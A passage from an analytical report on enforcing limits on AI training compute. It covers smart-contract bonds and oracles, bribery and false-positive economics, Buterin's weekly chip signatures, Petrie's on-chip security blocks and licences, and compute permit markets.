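Suppose an employee tells the auditor about the secret job of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the customer's invoices and the network records confirm it. The provider had declared that no other run on its chips exceeded 10^23 FLOP, and its bond in a smart contract depends on that claim. The auditor now knows the claim was false, but the bond does not move until someone sends the contract a transaction.

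### From a finding to a payment

The transaction can be short. It identifies the declaration by its Merkle root, gives the number of the false claim, and includes the auditor's signature and a hash of the evidence file. The contract checks that the signing key belongs to an authorised auditor, that the provider posted this root, that the reporting deadline hasn't passed, and that no earlier report has taken the bond. It then freezes the bond, waits a fixed time in case the provider appeals, and pays out.

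None of these checks examines the job itself, so an auditor could invent a job and still send a report that passes them. The hash of the evidence lets an appeals panel confirm later that it is reading the same file the auditor had at the time. Numbering the claims lets the contract apply different penalties, such as a small one for a late filing and the whole bond for a hidden run.

Dienbauer, Pittl and Schikuta (2026), in *A Penalty-Aware Cloud Monitoring System Based on Blockchains*, automate payments of this kind for ordinary cloud services. The customer pays the fee into a contract in advance, and both sides agree on a monitoring service, such as Amazon's CloudWatch or an independent one. If the monitor reports a breach of the agreed terms, the contract refunds part of the fee to the customer. The provider gets the rest at the end. If several monitors disagree, a rule in the contract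 decides which one counts. The prototype runs on Hyperledger Fabric, a permissioned ledger, rather than Ethereum.

That arrangement works because the customer wants bad service exposed. In a hidden training run, the customer and the provider both want secrecy, and the customer would be unlikely to pay for the job through a contract that others can inspect. The provider therefore has to put up its own money, and someone outside the deal has to make the report.

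### Ways to deliver the report

| How the report arrives | Who has to be honest | Cost | Delay after the finding | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor signs it | That auditor | One audit | Minutes | Bribery, error or a stolen key |
| Several auditors sign it | Enough of them to reach the threshold | Several audits | Days or weeks, if each checks the evidence | Collusion, or a mistake they share |
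| An attested program signs it | The chip's maker and the data source | Little per report | Seconds | A compromised chip, or false data |
| Someone proves what a website showed | The website and the oracle nodes | Little per report | Under a minute | False data on the website |
| The contract accepts it unless someone objects | At least one well-informed objector | Little, unless there is a dispute | Days or longer | Nobody knows enough to object |

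Prediction markets, where people bet on events, already use several of these designs. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, staff at the US exchange Kalshi settle each bet using sources the exchange named in advance, and a committee reviews unclear cases. A national regulator could similarly decide cases itself and sign its verdicts with one official key. It already has the legal authority to decide, so extra signatures would mainly protect against a corrupt official or a stolen key.

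If no single auditor is trusted, it makes more sense to use several, and the contract might require signatures from five out of seven. This protects against independent mistakes much more than shared ones. In an experiment described in the same work, three AI models settled 1,189 questions from Kalshi. The best single model was right 82.4 per cent of the time, and a confidence-weighted vote raised this only to 83.4 per cent because the models tended to make the same errors. Letting the models debate lowered accuracy to about 76 per cent, as some switched from correct answers in response to confident arguments from others. Human auditors may behave differently, but seven firms that use the same replay software will share its bugs. Auditors should at least commit to their verdicts before they see one another's.

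Town Crier is an oracle system that runs inside a protected part of a processor and replaces the auditor's signature with an attestation. It fetches data from a website over a secure connection, checks a requested statement about the data, and signs the answer. Allen and colleagues consider this type of hardware the only practical choice for large computations on private data, such as checking three months of server logs. The auditor should run the program on its own machine, because a provider that owns the machine could extract the key.

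A claim can also stand unless someone objects. UMA, an oracle used by the prediction market Polymarket, accepts a claim backed by a deposit if nobody disputes it within a set period of two hours to two days. If someone does dispute it, which happens with only about 1.5 per cent of claims, holders of UMA's token vote over 48 to 96 hours, and those who vote for the wrong answer lose money.

Two days is too short for a compute audit, since repeating 300 steps of the declared run on 512 H100s would take six and a half days. The design also works much better for claims that accuse the provider than for claims that certify its compliance. A provider falsely accused in the claim "The provider ran a hidden job" has the knowledge and the motive to object. But if the claim is "The provider complied", hardly anyone outside the building can tell whether to object, and a contract that treats their silence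 as agreement will approve false declarations.

### Authentic bills with false contents

The contract can't replace the auditor with billing records that a user fetches from the provider over an ordinary secure web connection, because the user can't prove to others what the website sent. These connections use a protocol called TLS, in which the user and the website share the key that authenticates the data, so the user could have forged the data.

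*DECO* (Zhang, Maram et al., 2019) gets around this by splitting the user's copy of the key between the user and a verifier. The user has to commit to the website's reply before learning the whole key, so the user can't forge it. The user can then prove a statement about the reply in zero knowledge. A customer could log in to the provider's billing page and prove that its invoice shows 26.7 million chip-hours, without revealing the price. The provider wouldn't have to change its website and might not notice.

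In tests over a long-distance connection, the joint set-up took 2.85 seconds, the query took 2.52 seconds, and the proofs took another 3 to 13 seconds. DECO also has to stop numbers from being quoted out of context, since "26.7 million" might be a genuine number from a different quarter's invoice. A smart contract can't take part in the set-up, so oracle nodes do it on its behalf. The contract has to rely on the nodes' reports, although it can collect reports from several nodes and take the majority answer. The proofs reveal to the nodes only whether the statement is true.

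In a faster version, the oracle relays the traffic between the user and the website. Allen and colleagues prefer the slower version when the stakes are high, because an attacker who reroutes internet traffic can defeat the relay. Companies sell both versions as "zkTLS", a name they also use for systems like Town Crier, which contain no zero-knowledge proofs.

DECO proves where a record came from, but not that the record is true. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume an honest server, and in a compute audit the server belongs to the company under suspicion. The provider can leave a secret job out of its billing database, or bill it as "storage" to a subsidiary. The website then sends the false invoice over a genuine connection, so the proof is valid and the contract accepts it.

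Records from a company with nothing to gain are better evidence. If the provider's bank statement shows a payment of $50 million that appears on none of its invoices, the auditor has a good reason to investigate. However, the provider decides which accounts to log in to, so it can use DECO to prove that a payment exists but not that it has shown every account.

Oracles that faithfully report bad data have already caused losses in finance. Caldarelli describes how an attacker can exploit a brief error in an asset's price. The oracle passes on the wrong price, and the attacker drains money from an application that relies on it. His examples are incidents at the trading and lending services Compound and dYdX. The oracle attacks of 2022 mentioned earlier cost a little under $10 million each on average, if the second-hand total is right. Averaging prices over time helps against brief errors, but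 it wouldn't help against a provider that files false bills all quarter.

### How large the bond has to be

Say the provider gains G from the secret job and loses its bond, S, with probability q. If it cares only about the average result, which economists call being risk-neutral, cheating is worth

G − qS

The provider is deterred if this is negative, so the bond has to satisfy

S > G / q

Suppose the customer pays $50 million for the secret job and q is 0.6. The bond must exceed $50 million / 0.6, or about $83 million. The provider's $50 million gain is high for nine days of its chips, which would ordinarily bring in about $7 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The customer is paying about seven times the normal price to keep the job secret.

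The probability q has to cover every step from the job to the payment. If the auditor has a 75 per cent chance of finding the job, and a finding has an 80 per cent chance of getting through the reporting process and any appeal, q is 0.6. A lower q requires a much larger bond. At a q of 0.1, which may be realistic for a cluster the provider never declared, the bond would have to be $500 million, about the price of all 16,384 chips at $30,000 each.

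The formula assumes that the provider keeps its gain even if it loses the bond. *EigenAI*, which describes a service for running models in a way that others can check, uses a different one:

(1 − q)G − qS < 0

Here anyone caught cheating also loses the gain, so a bond of $33 million would be enough in the example. A caption in the same paper gives a condition that matches G / q instead. The lower figure makes sense when a customer can refuse to pay for a wrong answer. It doesn't fit a hidden training run, because the customer already has the trained model and the provider already has the money.

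### What the bond costs an honest provider

An honest provider can lose its bond too. If the auditor wrongly reports an honest provider with probability a, honesty costs aS on average, and the bond only deters cheating if

S > G / (q − a)

A false-positive rate of 1 per cent per quarter raises the bond slightly, to $84.7 million. Su and colleagues reach a similar condition for their training checks. They can choose a deposit and a reward that make cheating unprofitable as long as a cheating provider is more likely to fail the check than an honest one.

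If the money could otherwise earn 8 per cent a year, locking up $84.7 million costs $1.7 million per quarter. The 1 per cent risk of losing it unfairly adds $850,000 on average. The total of about $2.5 million is 3.6 per cent of the $71 million that the chips would earn in a quarter at $2 an hour. That average cost may be bearable, but over ten years an honest provider would have a one-in-three chance of losing at least one bond, which is worth more than a full quarter's revenue.

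False positives from the silent hardware errors described earlier can ruin the scheme, so lowering their rate would help far more than raising the bond. If an auditor checks 1,000 full training steps and errors affect three of them on average, failing the provider on any mismatch would punish 95 per cent of honest providers. Cheats would fail only slightly more often, about 98 per cent of the time, so the bond would have to be about $1.7 billion.

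The contract also has to hold the money long enough for evidence to appear. If auditors may report a hidden job up to a year later, the provider needs four quarterly bonds at once, or $339 million, and the cost of locked capital rises to $6.8 million per quarter. A single bond for the whole year would be cheaper but would weaken deterrence after the first offence. A provider that has cheated once already has a 0.6 probability of losing the bond. Cheating again raises this to 0.84, which adds about $20 million to the provider's expected loss but brings in another $50 million.

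The bond's currency also matters. If the provider deposits a cryptocurrency that then loses 40 per cent of its value, the bond falls to $51 million and is no longer a deterrent. A stablecoin, a token designed to keep a fixed value in an ordinary currency, avoids this, but the company that issues it may be able to freeze it.

### The price of a silent auditor

Once the auditor has found the secret job, the provider stands to lose the whole bond, so it would pay a bribe of up to S, or $84.7 million, to prevent the report. A larger bond is a stronger deterrent, but it also increases the bribe the provider would be willing to pay.

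If exposure is certain, the reporters' joint loss from taking a bribe must exceed S. If the chance of discovery is only 50 per cent, the threshold doubles to $169 million. The loss can include a deposit, future fees, a professional licence or a prison sentence. Even an honest small firm that earns $500,000 from the audit would struggle to put up this much.

To stop a report, the provider only has to bribe the cheapest group of auditors able to block it, so the stakes should be set by what that group would lose. If the contract requires five of seven signatures, three auditors can block the report by refusing to sign, so each needs at least $28 million at stake. If it requires four, the provider has to bribe four auditors, and $21 million each is enough. But the lower threshold also makes it easier for a rival to buy a false report, because the rival needs only four auditors instead of five.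 Chainlink, a large network of oracle operators, has proposed a scheme in which the necessary bribe grows faster than the sum of the operators' deposits, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*.

Paying reporters from the forfeited bond gives them a reason to refuse bribes. *EigenAI* proposes sharing the money between the party that raised the challenge and those who checked it. Su and colleagues use the provider's deposit to cover the checking committee's fee. A share of $25 million would encourage an employee to report violations, but it would also reward auditors for inventing them.

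The reward also lets the provider recover some of its money. If the provider expects to get caught, it can have an accomplice report the job first and collect the reward. A 30 per cent reward would cut the true penalty to 70 per cent of the bond, and the bond would have to rise to roughly $120 million to have the same effect. The contract could pay the reward only to people whose identity the regulator has checked, and burn the rest or send it to the treasury.

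### When no bond is large enough

Suppose the provider can raise at most W for a bond and values the violation at V. Deterrence requires a bond above V / q, so the provider can't be deterred if V is greater than qW. If V is greater than W, even certain detection won't deter it, because it would accept losing the whole bond.

This happens more easily than the $50 million example suggests, because the customer can cover the provider's loss. Say the secret model is worth $500 million to the customer. The customer can pay the provider $50 million for the job, promise another $84.7 million if the bond is lost, and still make a large profit. The contract can't detect this promise. The bond must therefore be based on the joint gain of everyone in the deal. At a q of 0.6, it would have to be $833 million, well above the price of all the provider's chips.

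A developer might value a model at many billions of dollars if it expects the model to give it control of an industry, and so might a government that sees the model as a military advantage. A provider may also use a subsidiary that owns little besides the bond. Petrie and colleagues point out that a rule enforced inside the chip prevents a violation without anyone having to identify and punish the violator. Bonds are better suited to ordinary commercial temptations, such as skipping an expensive check or hiding a job for a few million dollars.

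### Slashing developers who can't prove compliance

The contract could also impose a penalty when a party doesn't prove good conduct, even if no one has accused it. Allen and colleagues discuss this idea in their 2026 survey, in a section on organisations that use token-holder votes to govern AI development. A vote can automatically change a program on the ledger, but not how a company trains a model elsewhere. Allen and colleagues suggest that developers could put up a stake and lose it if they don't submit proof that they trained a model according to the community's decisions.

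The contract could rely less on oracles by verifying a zero-knowledge proof itself and treating a missing proof like a missed deadline. The only people left for the provider to bribe would be those who maintain the contract.

But Allen and colleagues warn that existing methods fall far short of what state-of-the-art models would require. For now, a contract with this rule would take the stake of every frontier developer, honest or not, since none could produce the proof. Allen and colleagues list enforcement as an open research question and say that governance decisions cannot be enforced effectively until verifiable training matures. Even a mature proof would not detect the secret job, because it would cover only the declared run.

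### What existing networks penalise

Several blockchain projects already rent out computing power and punish suppliers who fail to deliver, though their rules are much more modest than a ban on undeclared training. *SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of blockchain-based AI projects, lists each project's main security mechanism. The entry for io.net, a GPU marketplace, is "Reward + Slash". Render Network uses reputation and a proof that the supplier produced the requested images, and Akash relies on its ledger's consensus. The list doesn't show how often anyone has lost money under these mechanisms.

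In the network described in *Ratio1* (2025), a contract holds the developer's payment while a supplier runs the job, and releases it if the supplier stays online for 30 set periods. A supplier with too much downtime gets a lower score, and the network moves the job to another machine. The main penalty is therefore lost income for being offline. The supplier could run any number of other jobs on its spare chips without breaking this rule.

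In the EigenAI design, anyone can challenge a published answer. A committee then repeats the calculation on protected hardware and compares the results byte by byte. The operator keeps its stake only if at least two-thirds of the committee reproduce its answer. "Light audits" by a small group carry no penalty and mainly help find answers worth challenging.

Under this rule, in a committee of nine with equal votes, the operator needs six matching results. If only five match, the published algorithm slashes the operator, even though most of the committee agreed with the operator's result. A group with slightly more than a third of the votes could therefore punish an honest operator, which is why the design assumes that at least two-thirds of the stake is honest.

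It is also unclear how much of this is in use. EigenCompute, a related service from the company behind EigenAI, relied on trusted hardware when it launched in autumn 2025. Token-based penalties and zero-knowledge proofs were planned for later, according to SiliconANGLE's *EigenCloud launches platform for ‘verifiable’ AI infrastructure* (2025).

The closest equivalent to a false compute declaration in these networks is a supplier lying about how powerful its machines are. Allen and colleagues say networks need ways to catch and penalise such lies, but treat the design of those penalties as an open problem. These networks show that contracts can hold deposits and withhold payments at scale, but they have seldom been tested against offences that both sides of a deal want to hide.

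### Appeals and faulty software

A simple software fault could cost an honest provider its bond. Suppose the contract enforces the ceiling of 4 × 10^25 FLOP from the earlier example, which the developer meant as model FLOP. The declared run complies because it used 3.8 × 10^25 model FLOP. If an update makes the auditor's software report hardware FLOP instead, the contract receives 5.1 × 10^25 and takes the bond. The signatures would still be genuine and the nodes would still agree on the result, so neither check would catch the error.

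Faults can also start in the hardware. During tests of EigenAI, faulty memory made repeated runs give different answers, which could have caused an honest operator to lose its stake. The engineers fixed this by requiring error-correcting memory.

Dienbauer and colleagues consider it an advantage that nobody can modify a running contract. This protects both sides from each other, but it also makes mistakes in the code permanent. A contract for bonds of this size should have a pause function and a way to correct errors, although whoever controls these functions has power over the money.

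Allen and colleagues describe how some ledger communities have "security councils", small groups of trusted people who can jointly overturn a vote if they suspect fraud. For a compute bond, a similar panel could have 60 days to review the evidence while the contract keeps the money frozen. Its members should not be the auditors who made the finding. They would also need access to confidential records, so the panel might have to meet in the same kind of secure facility used for the original checks.

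An appeals panel creates a new target for bribery. If three votes out of five can release the bond, the provider only has to bribe three members, however many auditors signed the report. Those three must therefore also stand to lose more than S in total. Judges with careers and reputations to protect may meet this condition more easily than anonymous token holders.

As a last resort, EigenAI's design relies on a social fork, in which enough participants agree to continue from a version of the ledger that abandons the corrupted result and punishes the dishonest committee. This may be credible after an enormous theft that affects everybody, but participants seem unlikely to split a ledger over a disputed FLOP count.

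### Courts, regulators and states

A court can't reverse an entry on a public ledger, but it can order whoever received the money to pay it back. Recovering the money is much easier if the bond goes to a regulator or a named company than if it goes to anonymous accounts. Allen and colleagues note that legal liability is unclear for systems that a group governs. A provider that lost $84.7 million because token holders voted mistakenly might not know whom to sue.

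The provider and the regulator would therefore need an ordinary written agreement alongside the smart contract. It should define the violation, name the auditors, set the standard of evidence, and say which court or arbitrator makes the final decision. A bank guarantee could then replace much of what the smart contract does. The bank promises to pay the regulator when it receives a signed finding, and the provider may not have to lock up the full amount in cash.

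Courts and regulators are slower than smart contracts, but they can reach assets outside the bond. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a fine of 3 per cent of revenue would be $600 million, about seven times the bond in the example. Courts and regulators can also cancel licences and prosecute managers, penalties that the provider's customer can't easily offset with money. Within one country, the bond is best used as a quick first payment, with legal penalties added in serious cases.

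Two states may have no court that both accept and no police to enforce its rulings. A government could refuse to post a bond, or post one and accept losing it in exchange for a strategic advantage. It could order companies on its territory to stop running ledger nodes, or pressure a stablecoin's issuer to freeze the deposit. It could also protect bribed auditors from prosecution, which would remove much of the penalty meant to keep them honest.

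False alarms are also more dangerous here. Suppose a treaty covers 20 large data centres, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false finding per quarter. The chance of at least one false finding in a year is about 55 per cent. If each finding automatically seized a deposit or released the other side from its limits, the treaty could break down within a year or two even if nobody cheated. A finding should first trigger a reversible step, such as an extra inspection or freezing the deposit, and leave the penalty to negotiators who can look at the evidence.

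## Signatures and permits that control whether chips run

If no bond is large enough to deter a violation, a chip that needs permission to run could prevent it. The permission would pass from the ledger to the data centre, as with the smart lock described earlier, so nobody would have to report the chips' activity to a contract. This would only work if the chip did not run without permission.

### Buterin's weekly signatures

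In his essay *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin describes a trusted chip that manufacturers would fit to industrial AI hardware. The hardware could keep running only if the chip received three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military affiliation. The scheme would exclude consumer devices, and Buterin expects the nuisance of going online every week to create resistance to including them later.

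The signatures would be device-independent. The signed message might read "Chips may run in the week of 5 October 2026", without naming a machine or an owner. The same three signatures then work on every chip, and anyone who has them can pass them on. The bodies can therefore let all the chips run or none, but they can't stop a single provider for hiding a job. Buterin sees this as an advantage because a government that orders a shutdown by law can easily exempt its own military, while signatures that work on every chip leave no practical way to exempt anyone.

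He prefers legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI, and would support the hardware scheme only if he became convinced that liability was too weak. The aim would be to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment, such as when a nearly superintelligent AI starts doing things that risk catastrophe. He calls both liability and the hardware pause stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

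### What publication on a ledger adds

Even device-independent signatures can be kept secret. The three bodies could sign for the week, send the signatures to one favoured government and tell everyone else that they had refused. To prevent this, Buterin suggests optionally having each chip require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures appeared on a blockchain, where every owner can copy them.

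A chip can't look up the ledger for itself, so it would have to check the signatures of the nodes that approved the block. The three bodies could still cheat by persuading the operators of enough nodes to approve a block that nobody else sees, but many more people would then know the secret.

Chips could also use the ledger to check the date, a problem Buterin's short sketch leaves open. Suppose a provider keeps 1,000 chips in a warehouse for a year and saves all 52 weeks of published signatures. If the provider can set the chips' clocks back, those chips can run for a year after the bodies stop signing. To prevent this, each chip could generate a random number when it starts and wait for the owner to post it on the ledger. The block containing the number must be newer than the number, so the chip can use the block's date to determine that the saved signatures have expired.

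### Approving one run at a time

Ansari's 2026 taxonomy of hardware governance includes multiparty control, a more selective idea in which a large training run starts only after several parties have approved it with cryptographic signatures. Ansari compares this to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the signatories could be all, or a majority, of a chosen set of governments.

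| | Weekly signatures | Approval of individual runs |
|---|---|---|
| What the parties sign | One message for all industrial chips | A request for one training run |
| What a refusal stops | Every chip in the scheme | That run |
| Whether they can favour someone | No, if chips require publication | Yes |
| Most suitable use | A worldwide pause | Enforcing a treaty or licence case by case |

Signatories who approve individual runs could refuse a provider that hid a job, but they could also refuse a company they disliked. Ansari finds that no prototype exists and rates the idea "speculative", the lowest of four levels of readiness. Nobody has settled how to choose the signatories, how to manage their keys, how much delay the approvals would add, or what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond.

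A ledger could at least expose favouritism by the authority that issues licences. Petrie and colleagues point out that an authority can easily prove it issued a licence but will struggle to prove it didn't issue one. If chips accepted only licences recorded on a ledger, anyone could check that no licence existed for a particular run.

### One approval, step by step

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design for the part inside the chip. Thousands of small "security blocks" would be spread across each AI chip, each controlling a piece of logic the chip needs, such as a circuit that adds numbers or directs data. Each block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy roughly 0.5 per cent of a chip like the H100. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them.

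Combined with multiparty control, the design could handle the declared run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP as follows:

1. **Request.** The provider sends three signatories the run's opening commitment, its ceiling of 4 × 10^25 FLOP and a list of the chips. Each security block generates a 128-bit random number, which the provider forwards.
2. **Signatures.** Each signatory checks the request and signs a licence that contains the random number and a usage allowance. A smart contract can record who has signed.
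3. **Check in the chip.** The block tests the signatures against public keys built into its circuits, confirms that the random number is its own, and adds the allowance to a counter.
4. **Use.** The counter falls by one each time the block performs an operation.
5. **Expiry.** At zero, the block stops its piece of logic until it receives a licence for a new random number.

The counter also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so the provider would then need new licences. The design uses licences that expire because an owner could block a "stop" message from reaching the chip.

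The random numbers prevent anyone from using a licence twice, but they require many licences. In Petrie's example, a million chips have 1,000 blocks each, and each block needs two licences a day, for a total of two billion licences a day. Buterin's scheme needs only three signatures a week for the whole world. A ledger could hold a daily Merkle root of Petrie's licences, but not the licences themselves.

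Petrie's licence also lets a chip run without specifying the workload. Once the signatories had approved the declared run, the provider could use the allowance for the secret job. To prevent this, the hardware would have to check that the chip is executing the approved run, which requires something like the guarantee processor described earlier.

### When a signatory does not answer

If each licence lasts a week, the 68-day run needs ten rounds of approval. If all three signatories must sign and each has a 1 per cent chance of not responding in any week, the run has about a 26 per cent chance of stopping at least once (1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 0.26). The provider could resume from saved weights, but a lost week would cost about $5.5 million at the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour.

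If any two of the three signatures are enough, the chance of a stop falls to about 0.3 per cent. However, two signatories could then approve a run that the third opposes, which a rival state might not accept.

The provider may be unable to tell whether a silent signatory is refusing, under attack or slow. A ledger can show that the request arrived on time. But a smart contract can't sign for the missing party, because every node can read the contract's data, including any private key stored there. The chip itself must therefore contain any fallback, such as a rule to accept two signatures after ten days of silence. An attacker could then remove a signatory's vote by cutting its connection for ten days.

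Petrie recommends that licences last long enough for engineers to restore communications, perhaps days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as emergency routes. Longer licences make accidental stops less likely but delay deliberate ones. If the signatories decide the day after issuing a weekly licence not to renew it, the example cluster can still perform more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP before the licence expires.

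### Tradable compute permits

A regulator could also limit total compute by issuing permits that companies can buy and sell. A smart contract is well suited to the bookkeeping. It can issue permits for 10^26 FLOP, record each sale, and mark a permit as spent when a provider assigns it to a training run. If the provider then tries to assign it to another run, the contract rejects the transaction.

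But the provider can spend one permit and then run two jobs, or run the secret job without a permit. Neither the extra job nor the secret one needs a transaction, so the contract can't block them. Preventing this requires meters that the provider doesn't control, or chips that stop when their allowance runs out.

Two proposals from early 2026 borrow from carbon markets, in which a government caps emissions and companies trade the right to emit. In a World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Joel Christoph proposes capping the total compute available for high-stakes training runs. Developers would need permits for these runs, and independent evaluators would help set a risk multiplier for each developer. The declared run would need permits for about 3 × 10^25 FLOP with a multiplier of 0.8, and 5.7 × 10^25 with a multiplier of 1.5.

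The multiplier gives developers a financial reason to invest in safety, but it also stops the cap from fixing how much compute they can use. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.5, permits for 10^26 FLOP would allow 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Christoph proposes enforcing the system with random audits and escalating penalties, and argues that cloud providers already meter, log and bill compute. As with provisioning audits, a dishonest provider can leave a job out of those records. Christoph acknowledges that developers might also split up their work to stay below the threshold.

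Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want to reduce energy use and help smaller companies compete. Their allowances cover the power used for inference and exempt training, so the declared run wouldn't need any. A regulator would give each company free allowances according to the formula

A = O × B × C

where O is the company's computing output in FLOP, B is a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP, and C is an adjustment that can simply be 1. Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computing and the benchmark allows one unit of power for each. An efficient company that needs only 80 allowances can sell 20 to a company that needs 120. But if both companies double their output, the formula doubles their allowances as well. The proposal therefore works more like an efficiency standard than a fixed cap.

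Bornstein and Bedi prove that trading reduces computation, but only in a simple model. If each unit of computing costs a and an allowance for it sells for b, a company's best choice falls from

(k/a)^(1/(k+1)) to (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

where k describes how quickly extra compute improves performance. With k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, the company cuts its use from 10 units to 5. The number of allowances it holds doesn't appear in the result, so the whole reduction comes from the price. If the regulator issued too many allowances, the price could collapse, as it did in the early years of the EU's carbon market. The proof also treats each company's allocation as fixed, although the formula above rewards companies that compute more with more allowances.

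### Old chips and stolen keys

Chips already sold would run without any of these signatures, and the new hardware would take years to develop and deploy. If the world's computing power then doubled every year and every new chip required signatures, the chips sold before the rule would supply about 6 per cent of the total after four years. A pause could then reach Buterin's goal of 90 per cent. But that 6 per cent would include every AI chip in use when the rule began, among them the ones that carried out the declared run, so regulators would still need registries and inspections for those chips.

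Anyone who steals the signing keys can approve anything. Requiring three signatures helps, because a thief with only two of the keys can't approve anything. Petrie also recommends storing keys in secure hardware and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft doesn't unlock them all. But batch keys would undermine Buterin's all-or-nothing rule, because the bodies could approve one batch and refuse another.

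Losing a key could be just as damaging. If every chip needs all three signatures and one body permanently loses its key, every chip stops for good, since the matching public key is built into the circuits and nobody can replace it. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each backup gives thieves another target.

### Captured signatories and failed ledgers

A government or company might gain control of the signatories. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disablement because it would give chip-producing countries, chiefly the United States, so much leverage. Ansari also warns that established AI companies could use central control over compute to hold back academic and open-source rivals.

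Buterin's all-or-nothing rule limits the favours that captured signatories can grant. But if every chip needs all three signatures, whoever controls one body can threaten to stop every chip. Petrie and colleagues mention the opposite arrangement, in which a licence from any one of several governments is enough. This prevents any one government from stopping the chips, but allows a single lax government to approve everything. A majority rule seems the most reasonable compromise for approving ordinary runs, since several governments would have to be captured before a run could be wrongly refused or approved.

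If chips require proof of publication on the ledger and the ledger stops working, the chips will shut down within a week even though all three bodies have signed. Chips could accept proofs from any of several ledgers, but bodies that wanted to authorise someone secretly would then only have to corrupt the weakest one. Ledgers also change their rules, and an old chip might not be able to check proofs made under the new rules. A transparency log signed by several independent monitors could provide the same proof of publication with simpler software, and would probably be the better choice for three messages a week.

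### Lawful users

A pause that removed 90 per cent of the world's computing power would affect hospitals and weather forecasters as well as AI developers. Buterin replies that the ability to pause would do developers little harm until someone used it, but that doesn't help the people who would lose access during a pause.

The chips could slow down instead of stopping. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that allow a set amount of computation, after which the chip either shuts down or continues at reduced capacity. Ansari cites a design from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. At that speed, the declared run would take more than 18 years, though some light work could continue.

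Petrie and colleagues propose a list of permitted uses that no authority could withdraw, which they compare to a bill of rights. The list could cover clusters too small to be dangerous and specific programs that authorities had signed as safe, such as common simulations or an approved AI model with its safeguards in place. They warn that regulators couldn't reliably fix mistakes in such a list, and that an approved model might later turn out to be dangerous.

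As described earlier, a weakness of exempting small clusters is that their owners could combine them for one large training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites DeepMind research that reduced the bandwidth needed between chips by about a factor of 100, which would make combining clusters easier.
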